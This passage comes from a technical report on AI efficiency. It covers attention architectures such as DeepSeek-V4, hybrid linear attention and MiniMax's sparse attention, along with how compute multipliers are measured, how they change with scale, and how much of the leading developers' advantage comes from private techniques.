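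*DeepSeek-V4* therefore merges tokens before selecting among them. Some layers use a learned weighted average to combine the entries of every few neighboring tokens into one, and the indexer chooses among these merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and then read all the entries. According to vLLM, an open-source project for running models, compression ranges from 4x to 128x. At a million tokens, that leaves 250,000 entries in the lightly compressed layers and about 7,800 in the others, few enough to read in full. Each layer also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged, because recent text usually matters most and a token can't use the merged entry for its own block, which would include later tokens.

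Raschka explains that latent attention makes each entry smaller, while V4 merges entries so that there are fewer of them. V4 also uses one list as both key and value, which halves the remaining storage.

DeepSeek estimates that at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10 percent of its cache, although V4-Pro uses more parameters per token. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 percent. V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of the cache in a common design with eight shared key-value heads. A factor of nearly two in this roughly 50-fold reduction comes from storing most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which a developer could also do with other designs.

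These costs are calculated for an extreme length, and they don't measure how the merging affects quality. V4's benchmark scores can't isolate that effect either, because DeepSeek changed so much else in the same model. Some detail is bound to be lost because, as Raschka points out, the model can use older text only in compressed form.

Later models also save on the selection step. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, describes how GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 select tokens in one layer and reuse the selection in later ones. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reuses some of the stored keys and values across layers.

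### Replacing most layers with a fixed-size state

Linear attention removes the softmax. Without the exponentials, the sum can be rearranged:

output = Σ (q · k_i) × v_i = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) × q = S × q

S is a square table of d × d numbers. Each new token adds its own contribution, v kᵀ, after which the model can discard that token's key and value. The cost per token no longer grows with the length of the text, and neither does the memory. With d = 128, a head's table holds 16,384 numbers after a hundred tokens or after a million. (*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) counts d² + d, because the classic version also keeps a running total for scaling the output.)

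This saves no memory on short texts. A layer with 128 such heads holds about 2.1 million numbers, as many as V3's latent cache needs for about 3,600 tokens.

The bigger drawback is that a fixed table can't hold an unlimited text exactly. When two tokens have similar keys, their values land in the same cells and blur together. Newer versions correct for this. Before writing a value, the layer works out what the table already returns for that key and adds only the difference:

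S ← S + β × (v − S × k) kᵀ

The factor β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. Gated DeltaNet, used in Alibaba's Qwen models, and Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use this rule and also gradually fade old contents.

But purely linear models may lose some of full attention's ability to retrieve and match details far back in the text, as *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. Most developers therefore build hybrids, in which some layers keep a full record of the tokens. Moonshot's Kimi Linear has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of latent attention, and Tan and colleagues list the same ratio for the much larger Kimi K3.

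Only every fourth layer has a cache that grows with the text, so the ratio alone cuts the cache by about three quarters on long texts. In a model of V3's dimensions with 15 latent layers and 46 linear ones, the cache at 128,000 tokens would shrink from the 9 GB needed with latent attention in every layer to about 2.2 GB, plus 0.2 GB for the tables. Compared with 128 separate heads in every layer, the cache would be more than 200 times smaller, with nearly all of the saving due to latent attention.

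A developer can also convert a trained Transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its full-attention layers. The choice of layers matters because replacing a critical one can damage the model. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this choice as a search for which full-attention layers to keep for the best performance after some further training.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

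The best-known case against these changes comes from MiniMax, which had already adopted one of them. In January 2025, it released MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid of linear and full attention. In October, it released M2, which uses full attention in every layer and reduces the cache only by sharing heads. MiniMax (2025) published its reasons on October 30, and *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, signed by M2's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, also sets them out.

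The main reason was that the company couldn't tell what it was losing. On the standard tests of the time, such as MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax developed new tests for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun wrote that it was unclear whether those tests would still be predictive at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses.

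Harder tasks also need more computing power before a difference stands out from the noise. Software was another obstacle. Sun estimated that linear attention should in theory start to save computing power at a few thousand tokens, which fits the arithmetic above, but many linear designs are limited by the speed of memory access even in training. They are also more sensitive to rounding, so their tables are harder to store in 8 bits. And they lacked good support for prefix caching, which reuses stored work when many requests begin with the same text.

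Sun gives no scores for the reasoning deficit. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports scores for a different shortcut that MiniMax tried, sliding-window attention, which restricts most layers to reading recent tokens. MMLU and MATH scores hardly changed. But on a test of finding the most common words in a text, the score fell from 90 to 72 at 128,000 tokens, though there was no difference at 32,000. On translation using a grammar book supplied in the prompt, the score fell from 60 to 45 in one direction. After further training, the results on agent tasks were mixed. The score for fixing real software bugs fell from 54.7 to 50.2, while the score on one customer-service test rose from 62.3 to 67.5.

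This is good evidence that short benchmarks can miss damage at long range, but weaker evidence against efficient attention in general, because MiniMax switched a model from full to windowed attention partway through training. Sun suspects that the model had already formed the heads it uses to find information in distant text, and that later training could hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start might have done better. Unlike a learned selector, a fixed window also discards distant text regardless of its content.

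By June 2026, MiniMax had changed its mind again, and Sun co-wrote *MiniMax Sparse Attention*. The method groups tokens into blocks of 128. A small indexer picks 16 blocks for each group of heads, always including the current block, so each head attends to at most 2,048 tokens. Because each block is either picked or left out, the ordinary training loss can't improve the indexer. MiniMax instead trains the indexer to match the weights that the main attention computes on the selected tokens.

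Lai and colleagues ran a much better test than a comparison of finished products by training models that differed only in their attention. Each had 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The loss curves of the full and sparse versions were nearly indistinguishable. Sparse attention scored 67.2 on MMLU against 67.0 for full attention, 77.5 against 75.0 on a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, and 66.6 against 67.7 on BIG-Bench Hard. The team also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention and extended it to long texts. At 128,000 tokens, it scored almost the same as the original overall, but 32.5 against 34.6 on the subset for searching and ranking documents.

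The savings grow with context length. At a million tokens, attention FLOP per token were 28.4x lower than with full attention using the same shared heads. On Nvidia H800 chips, the measured speedup was 14.2x for reading a prompt and 7.6x for writing. The FLOP saving is limited because the indexer still compares every pair of tokens, though with less compute. With the model's dimensions and an index length of 128, the paper's compute formula reproduces the 28.4x and gives a maximum of 32x at any length. The same formula gives a saving of 16x at 131,072 tokens, 6.4x at 32,768 and none at 4,096.

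MiniMax's sparse attention largely answers the company's own objection about software. It keeps the softmax and the ordinary cache, and Lai and colleagues say they chose it partly to reuse existing tools. The objection about evaluation is less fully answered. Several of the tests on which the sparse model matched full attention are ones on which the 2025 hybrid had also looked fine, and MiniMax-M3, the product that uses the method, has about four times as many parameters as the test model. Even so, the matched training runs are the strongest evidence for any of the newer designs described here.

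### What leading open models used in 2026

Tan and colleagues recorded the attention designs of eleven high-scoring open-weight models on September 22, 2026. In the table, "fixed-state" means layers of the linear type.

| Model | Attention layers |
|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | Full attention with shared heads throughout |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 60 sliding-window layers, 10 full |
| MiniMax-M3 | 57 block-selecting layers, 3 full |
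| GLM-5.3 | Latent attention with token selection, reused across layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Merged entries, with selection in the lightly merged layers |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Merged and selected entries, partly reused across layers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 fixed-state layers, 11 with token selection |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 fixed-state layers for each sparse one |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T and Qwen3.8-27B | 3 fixed-state layers for each full one |
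| Kimi K3 | 3 fixed-state layers for each latent one |

Only K2-Horizon uses plain full attention in every layer, much as M2 did. None of the eleven models relies on fixed-size states alone, which suggests that the worry about retrieving exact details was justified. In the survey's wider sample, hybrids made up 9 of 25 releases in 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to September. Tan and colleagues warn against reading the list as a ranking of attention designs, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

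### How much of a model should be attention?

Besides choosing how attention works, developers have to decide how many parameters to give it. Bian, Yu and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Amazon studied this decision in *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025). They trained more than 200 dense models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping the number of layers fixed at each size and varying the model's width and the ratio of feed-forward to attention parameters.

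Loss followed a U-shaped curve for each setting, rising toward either extreme. The best ratio for loss was around 1.0, according to the team's summary, *Making LLMs faster without sacrificing accuracy*. The standard Transformer has a ratio of about 2, and Llama 3.2 1B has 4.8. By this measure, existing small models give too small a share to attention.

Llama's choice makes sense for speed, though, because fewer attention parameters mean fewer heads and a smaller cache. The ratio that gives the lowest loss can therefore be slow to run. A 1-billion-parameter model built for the lowest loss reached 2.782, against 2.803 for the Llama design, but generated text 33 percent more slowly. A second model, built for speed at equal quality, had nearly the same loss as Llama and ran 21 to 47 percent faster, depending on the serving software. It was wider, had a ratio of 3.6 and shared keys and values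 more. Sharing affected loss so irregularly that finding the right amount took trial and error.

On a scaling curve with an exponent of 0.05, the drop in loss from 2.803 to 2.782 is equivalent to using about 1.16x the training compute, or more if part of the loss is irreducible. At 3 billion parameters, the corresponding drop was only 0.006, equivalent to about 1.05x. These training gains are small and may not carry over to mixtures of experts hundreds of times larger.

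### Why pretraining gets hardly any cheaper

Most savings in attention apply to long texts, but developers do most of their pretraining on short ones. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Comparing and mixing one pair of tokens takes about 5 million FLOP across all of V3's heads and layers. An average token in such a sequence has about 2,000 others before it, so this work takes about 10 billion FLOP per token. Computation with the model's parameters takes another 74 billion FLOP per token. Even if DeepSeek could have done all the comparing and mixing without using any compute or losing quality, the training multiplier would have been only 1.14x.

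At the end of a 128,000-token text, the same step takes 640 billion FLOP per token, more than eight times as much as the computation with the parameters. A method that removes most of that compute is a large compute multiplier for anyone running the model on long documents. The V3 report makes the same distinction, crediting latent attention with efficient inference and the mixture of experts with economical training. Sun wrote that anyone who wanted the same quality from fewer training tokens would probably bet on something other than efficient attention.

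Some training does use long texts. After pretraining, DeepSeek extended V3's context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in two short stages, which took 4 percent of its total GPU hours. Reinforcement learning may matter more, because the model has to write long answers before the developer can score them, and much of that work is inference. Lai and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a setting where the compute needed for long texts dominates. A developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning can therefore save training compute with better attention, even if its pretraining loss stays the same.

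## How is a multiplier measured, and does it hold at larger scale?

The most direct way to measure a multiplier is to train the old and new designs at full size. No company can afford that for every idea, so researchers compare much smaller models and extrapolate. Even a careful comparison of small models can give the wrong answer at full size, and many published comparisons have not been careful.

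### From training runs to a number

Researchers begin by training the old design, called the baseline, at several sizes and fitting the scaling law L(C) = E + k × C^(−a) to the final losses. They then train the new design. If a run with C_new FLOP ends at loss L_new, the baseline curve gives the compute that the old design would have needed to get there, and the multiplier is

m = (k / (L_new − E))^(1/a) / C_new

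The multiplier is the horizontal gap between the baseline's curve and the new design's curve on a chart of loss against compute. Measuring the gap at every size, or fitting a second curve to the new design, shows whether it widens or closes as compute grows.

A baseline with E = 1.7, k = 10 and a = 0.05 has a loss of 2.591 at 10²¹ FLOP. If the new design reaches 2.570 with the same compute, m is 1.62. But if random variation between runs moved the new loss up or down by only 0.005, m could be anything from about 1.4 to 1.8.

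Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe the developers' own versions of this procedure. The first calls the multiplier "efficiency gain" and the second calls it "compute efficiency", but the formula is the same. Reflection AI disregards any change below 5 percent, because random variation can produce differences of that size. The 5 percent gain that Betker valued at $5 million would be right at the limit of what its tests can detect.

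The choice of test can change a measured multiplier more than noise does. Diffusion language models fill in several missing tokens at once, while ordinary models write one token after another. An earlier study had found that diffusion models need 16 times the training compute. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) retested this with about 1,700 models in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. At each of five compute budgets, they trained seven to ten sizes of each design, found the best size, and drew the scaling curve through those best results. Under the old scoring method, their diffusion models needed 17.8 times the compute. That method gives only an upper limit on the loss, averaged over random token orders that the models never use in practice. When the team scored the same trained models exactly, in the order they do use, the multiplier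 fell to 12.8. Newer diffusion designs reduced it to between 3.0 and 7.8 at the block sizes now in use.

Wang and colleagues also changed two practices from the earlier work. They counted every operation instead of using the shortcut 6 × N × D, which omits part of the attention compute, because the omitted part is larger in some designs than in others. They also measured the gap only at losses that the ordinary models had reached. If they had extended a fitted curve to several times the largest budget, a small error in the exponent could have changed the answer substantially.

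### When the curves have different slopes

If two designs have the same exponent, the multiplier is the same at every scale. Suppose instead that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.050) with the old design and as C^(−0.055) with the new one. For equal losses, the old design's compute must grow as the new design's compute to the power 0.055/0.050, or 1.1. Dividing by the new design's compute leaves

m ∝ C^0.1

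The multiplier doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2. If the two designs perform equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, the new one has a 2x multiplier at 10²³ and a 4x multiplier at 10²⁶. At 10¹⁷ its multiplier is only 0.5x, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would reject it.

The multiplier for a mixture of experts appears to grow with compute, C. Under the formula of Tian and colleagues, it grows almost exactly as C^0.1 when 3.1 percent of the experts are in use.

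The Transformer may be a stronger case. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory and was used in most language models before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the multiplier grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Four later improvements to the Transformer shifted its curve but hardly changed the slope, since the exponent without them was 0.089.

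The team then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352x, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and text contributed another 3.7x. The correction replaced a rule that Kaplan and others published in 2020, which works well at the small scales where they tested it but wastes more compute as runs get larger. Everything else in the estimate, including 2x for mixtures of experts, contributed only 2.6x. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total of about 3,360x, measured in logarithms because the individual multipliers are multiplied together. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20x.

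The 3,360x figure is very uncertain. By the usual formula, the largest Transformer in the experiment took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the team extrapolated its curves to more than 60,000 times that compute. If the gap between the exponents is made 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total becomes 485x or 35,860x. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have worked out how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The 3.7x was calculated from published formulas and assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more certain than the total, because those changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation of the exponents that the team tried.

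Scale dependence also makes measured progress depend on the baseline. If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year on a larger budget and invents nothing, its multiplier over an LSTM still rises every year, by about 63 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' example, while its multiplier over an ordinary dense Transformer stays at 2x. The 2x figure assumes that the gain from a mixture of experts is the same at every scale, which Tian and colleagues' results contradict, but the same arithmetic applies to any two designs with different scaling slopes.

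### Gains that shrink

Multipliers can also fall as models grow. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ran the small GPT-2 experiments behind the figures Epoch AI published. They added one known improvement at a time to models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters and trained each for 50,000 steps. They calculated the multiplier by dividing the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a given loss by the number the altered model needed.

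| Change | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| The last three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Layer normalization keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, and rotary encoding marks position by rotating keys. Sanderson and colleagues classify both as independent of compute, meaning that they help at every scale. They helped at both sizes tested, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. The study's headline figure of 3.5x is for the smaller model.

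Their other category is improvements that help only at larger scale. It includes the two attention changes, whose multipliers rose toward 1, but the evidence for this category is weaker. In the larger model, both changes ended with a lower loss than the plain model, so by the study's own definition their multipliers should have been at least 1. FlashAttention, which doesn't change the result of the calculation, scored 1.06x in the small model, so errors of several percent are likely. Reflection AI also found little useful signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters, and the study's models are several times smaller than that.

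For multi-query attention, the study's summary uses a training multiplier of about 1x, taken from the method's original 2019 paper rather than the study's own experiments. In that paper, training took 13.0 microseconds per token with shared keys and values and 13.2 without, at nearly the same quality. Sharing them also cut the decoder's time to generate text from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8. A test of training compute alone would show almost no gain, even though the method made generation 12 times faster.

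### The untuned baseline

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Researchers spend more time tuning these settings for their own method than for the one they hope to beat, which can produce an apparent multiplier even when the new method is no better.

Many new optimizers have been advertised as 1.4x to 2x faster than AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that several of the papers making these claims had copied their AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore show a 2x gain over the copied recipe while being no better than AdamW with a corrected learning rate.

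For a fair comparison, they tuned AdamW and ten rivals in the same way, changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that lowered the loss, until no change helped. They did this for models of 130 million to 520 million parameters, then used the pattern in the results to predict good settings for 1.2 billion. No rival beat AdamW by more than about 1.4x. Muon, the optimizer that the forum comment put at 2x, gained roughly 1.3x to 1.4x in the smallest models and 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the average benchmark score was 66.98 with Muon and 67.15 with AdamW. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters put Muon slightly behind AdamW.

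The 1.1x gain is measured in training tokens, not time. Muon needs extra arithmetic at each step. A good implementation can keep this overhead below 10 percent, but even that could cancel most of the gain.

Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers depended on when during training they compared them. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while this happens. Comparing unfinished runs may therefore give the wrong ranking. The ranking also depended on the amount of training text. Muon led when models trained on about the Chinchilla amount, but an optimizer called Soap overtook it at eight to 16 times that amount.

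In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at New York University argued that Muon's gain had shrunk with model size in earlier work because researchers had not adjusted its settings correctly for larger models. When they used a rule that changes the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters during training) as the model gets wider, Muon's gain stayed near 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it quickly disappeared under the wrong rule. Wen and colleagues had checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search for AdamW. If the predictions were worse for Muon, that could explain part of the lost gain.

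In their next paper, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, the Stanford group (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) moved partway toward this view, linking the shrinking gains to the standard form of weight decay. They propose replacing it with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each parameter matrix and of its updates constant. In a post on the method, they put the speedup over ordinary weight decay at 20 to 30 percent. So a published multiplier fell from 2x to 1.1x and then partly recovered within about a year. The later results suggest that it had depended on also knowing how to adjust the settings with model size. A developer who copied Muon without that knowledge might see hardly any benefit in a large model.

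### FLOP and hours

Hardware utilization is the fraction of a chip's maximum calculating speed that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic. It is usually well below 100 percent because chips wait for memory and for each other. Reflection AI reports 21 percent for the steady part of its pretraining run on 6,144 Nvidia chips. The multiplier in training time equals the multiplier in FLOP times the ratio of the new design's utilization to the old one's.

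Microsoft AI compared two designs and found that one was better in FLOP and the other in training time. Its model alternates ordinary feed-forward layers with very sparse mixtures of experts, while the more common design puts a moderately sparse mixture in every layer. In FLOP, the common design with a shared expert was slightly better, at 1.03x. In training time on Microsoft's chips it scored 0.82x, meaning it took about 22 percent longer to reach the same loss. It therefore used the hardware only about 80 percent as efficiently (0.82 / 1.03). Microsoft AI kept the alternating design.

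The company nevertheless uses FLOP for most comparisons. Timing favors established designs because their software has been tuned for years, while counting FLOP shows how established and new designs would compare if engineers had put equal effort into both. This makes FLOP a sensible measure for deciding what to develop further, but the cost of a training run that starts next month depends on how long it takes.

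FlashAttention reduces training time but not FLOPs. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, it cut training from 484 minutes to 320, with a FLOP multiplier of 1.00x.

### How Microsoft AI chooses an architecture

Microsoft AI tests each proposal on what it calls a scaling ladder, a family of models that increase in size but keep the same proportions. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Within one experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter. The company fits a curve to the baseline ladder, calculates the proposal's multiplier at several sizes, and looks for gains that persist. It does this because the benefits of new designs and data "often diminish as the compute budget increases."

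The loss in these tests is a weighted score on nearly 40 private text collections, with code making up half the score, so the multiplier partly reflects Microsoft AI's priorities. When the company increased the experts in each sparse layer from 256 to 1,024 and kept eight running, the gain was 1.39x on code, 1.13x on text in other languages and 1.35x overall. With 512 experts, the overall gain was 1.19x. The company chose 512, accepting the smaller gain to keep training and inference efficient.

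One of Microsoft AI's failures shows why tests at several model sizes are necessary. For an earlier model, the company prepared two mixtures of training text, one with more science and mathematics and one with more code. In models with 5 billion active parameters, the science mixture gave a lower loss on science questions, as expected. At 23 billion active parameters, it was ahead early in training, but the code mixture overtook it midway, even on science. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which helped the smaller model more than the larger one. The test compared data rather than architectures, but if the company had stopped its ladder at 5 billion, it would have picked the wrong mixture.

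Even a good ladder differs from the final run in more than size. Microsoft AI does most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but trained the finished model on about 865. The optimizer results suggest that this difference can change a ranking. A full-size run may also have to repeat its best sources several times, while a small one has enough text to avoid repetition. Reflection AI therefore limits the text available to its small models so that they repeat each source about as often as the final model will.

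### Gains that overlap

Multiplying separately measured gains usually overstates the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured the four later Transformer improvements one by one, and the product was 3.55x. Adding all four to an old Transformer gave only 1.33x. Over the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. The researchers attribute the gap to how well a model's parts work together. An old part may hurt performance more in a modern design than it did in its original one, which would make its replacement look too valuable.

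Eight multipliers of 1.2x would combine to 4.3x if they were independent, but to about 2.7x if they overlapped in the same proportion as the LSTM-to-Transformer changes.

Developers can avoid most of the problem by measuring each gain on top of the last. Microsoft AI adds accepted changes to the next baseline, so a later 1.2x is a gain over a model that already includes them. Reflection AI also bundles many proposals from time to time, trains the next-largest model with all of them, and adopts the bundle only if the result matches the projection.

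### A multiplier that only its owner can test

Amodei gave typical sizes of 1.2x, 2x and 10x without naming a baseline or the scale at which Anthropic had measured them. A 2x gain over a neglected baseline at 10²⁰ FLOP is a very different discovery from a 2x gain over last month's best design at 10²⁵ FLOP, and outsiders can't tell which a company has made.

There are reasons to trust the private figures. A company that adopts a false multiplier wastes money on a worse model, and Microsoft AI's ladder goes far beyond the 1.4 billion parameters at which Qiu and colleagues stopped. Frontier companies that publish less probably test at least as carefully. But the optimizer researchers also had the chance to tune AdamW properly, and they missed an error that other groups found by working from published methods. When a multiplier is a compartmentalized secret, few people even inside the company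 can criticize it, and some of them may be the people who proposed it.

Outsiders could not always retest a method even if it were published. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips, which is too little compute to test a method that only starts to help at 10²⁴ FLOP. In an article for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips may be enough to spot such methods. Most independent researchers don't have that many chips, though it is a small number for a leading company. A rival with little compute might also gain little from stealing such a method.

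Outsiders can try to estimate all of a company's multipliers together from its models' benchmark results and training compute. In its estimate, Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and it left the possibility that savings vary with scale for future work. If a company had a secret method that worked only at the largest compute budgets, Epoch AI would therefore treat the gain as available to small developers too.

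## How much of a leading developer's advantage comes from private techniques?

Suppose that in January 2025 Company A needs 10 units of compute to train a model of a certain quality, and Company B needs 20. A year later, A needs 2 units for the same quality and B needs 4. Their shared progress has made both five times as efficient, and A has kept its 2x advantage. Meanwhile, Company C trains a small model on answers generated by A's model and matches the January 2025 quality with half a unit. The least compute needed to match the old model is now a twentieth of what it was.

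Only the 2x figure measures what A gains from techniques that B lacks, although people call all three figures algorithmic progress. The 2x may come partly from better data or engineering rather than architecture.

### What 809 models show

The most thorough attempt to separate private advantages from shared progress comes from three researchers at MIT, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Then they fitted this equation:

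ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀C + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the left side, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, or 80 percent to 90 percent. The period term depends on which of three periods a model was released in. The developer term has a fixed value for each of ten large developers, and the model term is what the other terms don't explain.

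A term t corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(t/0.789). The latest period's term is 0.692 relative to the earliest, so shared progress over roughly two years was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

Compute mattered far more at the frontier. The best model in the earliest period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the latest period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. The left side of the equation rose by 2.5 between them. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues also attribute 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they round to 80–90 percent.

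Technique mattered much more among small models. Google's Flan UL2 reached a score of 15 percent with 10²³·¹ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and developer-specific effects contributed about equally to this reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction is about 8,000-fold.

Some of this saving comes from how the compute was counted. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, and the 10²¹·⁴ FLOP figure seems to cover only the retraining. Nvidia's developer term is also the highest in the study, at about 61 times the efficiency of small developers.

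Differences within companies were almost as large as those between them. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile of its developer's range was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a mathematics test, it was 186 times as efficient. A company's staff presumably know most of the same techniques from one model to the next, so much of this spread must come from what each model was for and how closely its training text resembled the test. The same factors probably account for much of the gap between companies.

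The estimates for individual companies also change a lot with the sample. The table gives each developer's multiplier relative to Meta, calculated from the study's coefficients. Meta is a useful baseline for the more secretive companies because it published the methods and weights of its Llama models.

| Developer | All 809 models | 61 large models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.5x | 7x |
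| Google | 1.3x | 8x |
| Anthropic | 1.8x | 18x |
| OpenAI | 2.2x | 31x |
| xAI | 2.8x | 52x |

In the full sample, the slope on compute is steep, at 0.789, so most of the closed models' high scores are attributed to their compute. Among large models alone, the slope is 0.467, so more is attributed to differences between companies. The estimate of shared progress also rises, from 7.5x to about 51x. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the full sample are nearly as large as the estimates, so the study is poor evidence of how far ahead any one developer is, though it is good evidence that developers differ in efficiency.

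### Kaplan's figures, and what they do to the study

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan seemed to say the opposite. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in the past few years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish added that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute went into Anthropic's models, and that many had used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

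At least one careful outsider had guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he halved his estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He also pointed out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

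The MIT study depends on guesses of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the compute of their large models, so Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, and they call these figures very uncertain. The study lists GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is hard to believe because it is more than twice what Nesov now expects Anthropic to use on the frontier model it plans to start training in January 2027.

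If the figure is too high, the study gives compute too much credit and OpenAI's techniques too little. With the slope held at 0.789, compute's contribution to the gain of 2.5 would change as follows:

- At the study's estimate, it is 2.9.
- At a tenth of the estimate, it is 2.1.
- At a twentieth, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 1.9.
- At a hundredth, it is 1.3, about half the gain.

The model term of −1.3 also suggests that GPT-4.5's compute was overestimated. It means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 did relative to Meta's. An overestimate could explain this, but GPT-4.5 could also have been an inefficient model. If the compute estimates for all of OpenAI's models were five times too high, OpenAI's true multiplier would be five times the one in the study.

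A smaller effect works in the other direction. Overstating compute at the top of the range stretches the data horizontally and flattens the slope, which makes every multiplier look bigger. With 16 models out of 809, this should hardly matter for the full sample, but it may partly explain why the gaps among large models look so enormous.

Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the 16 models, and compute was still the dominant factor, so a few bad guesses can't explain the whole result. The rerun can't settle the question for OpenAI or Anthropic, though, because it leaves out the models whose private techniques are in doubt.

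Two of the study's other choices matter at least as much. It treats Llama 2 as the frontier in 2023, although GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was much better, so part of the 5,000-fold growth in compute is a jump from an open model to a closed one. It also leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because it has no data on the compute they use to do this.

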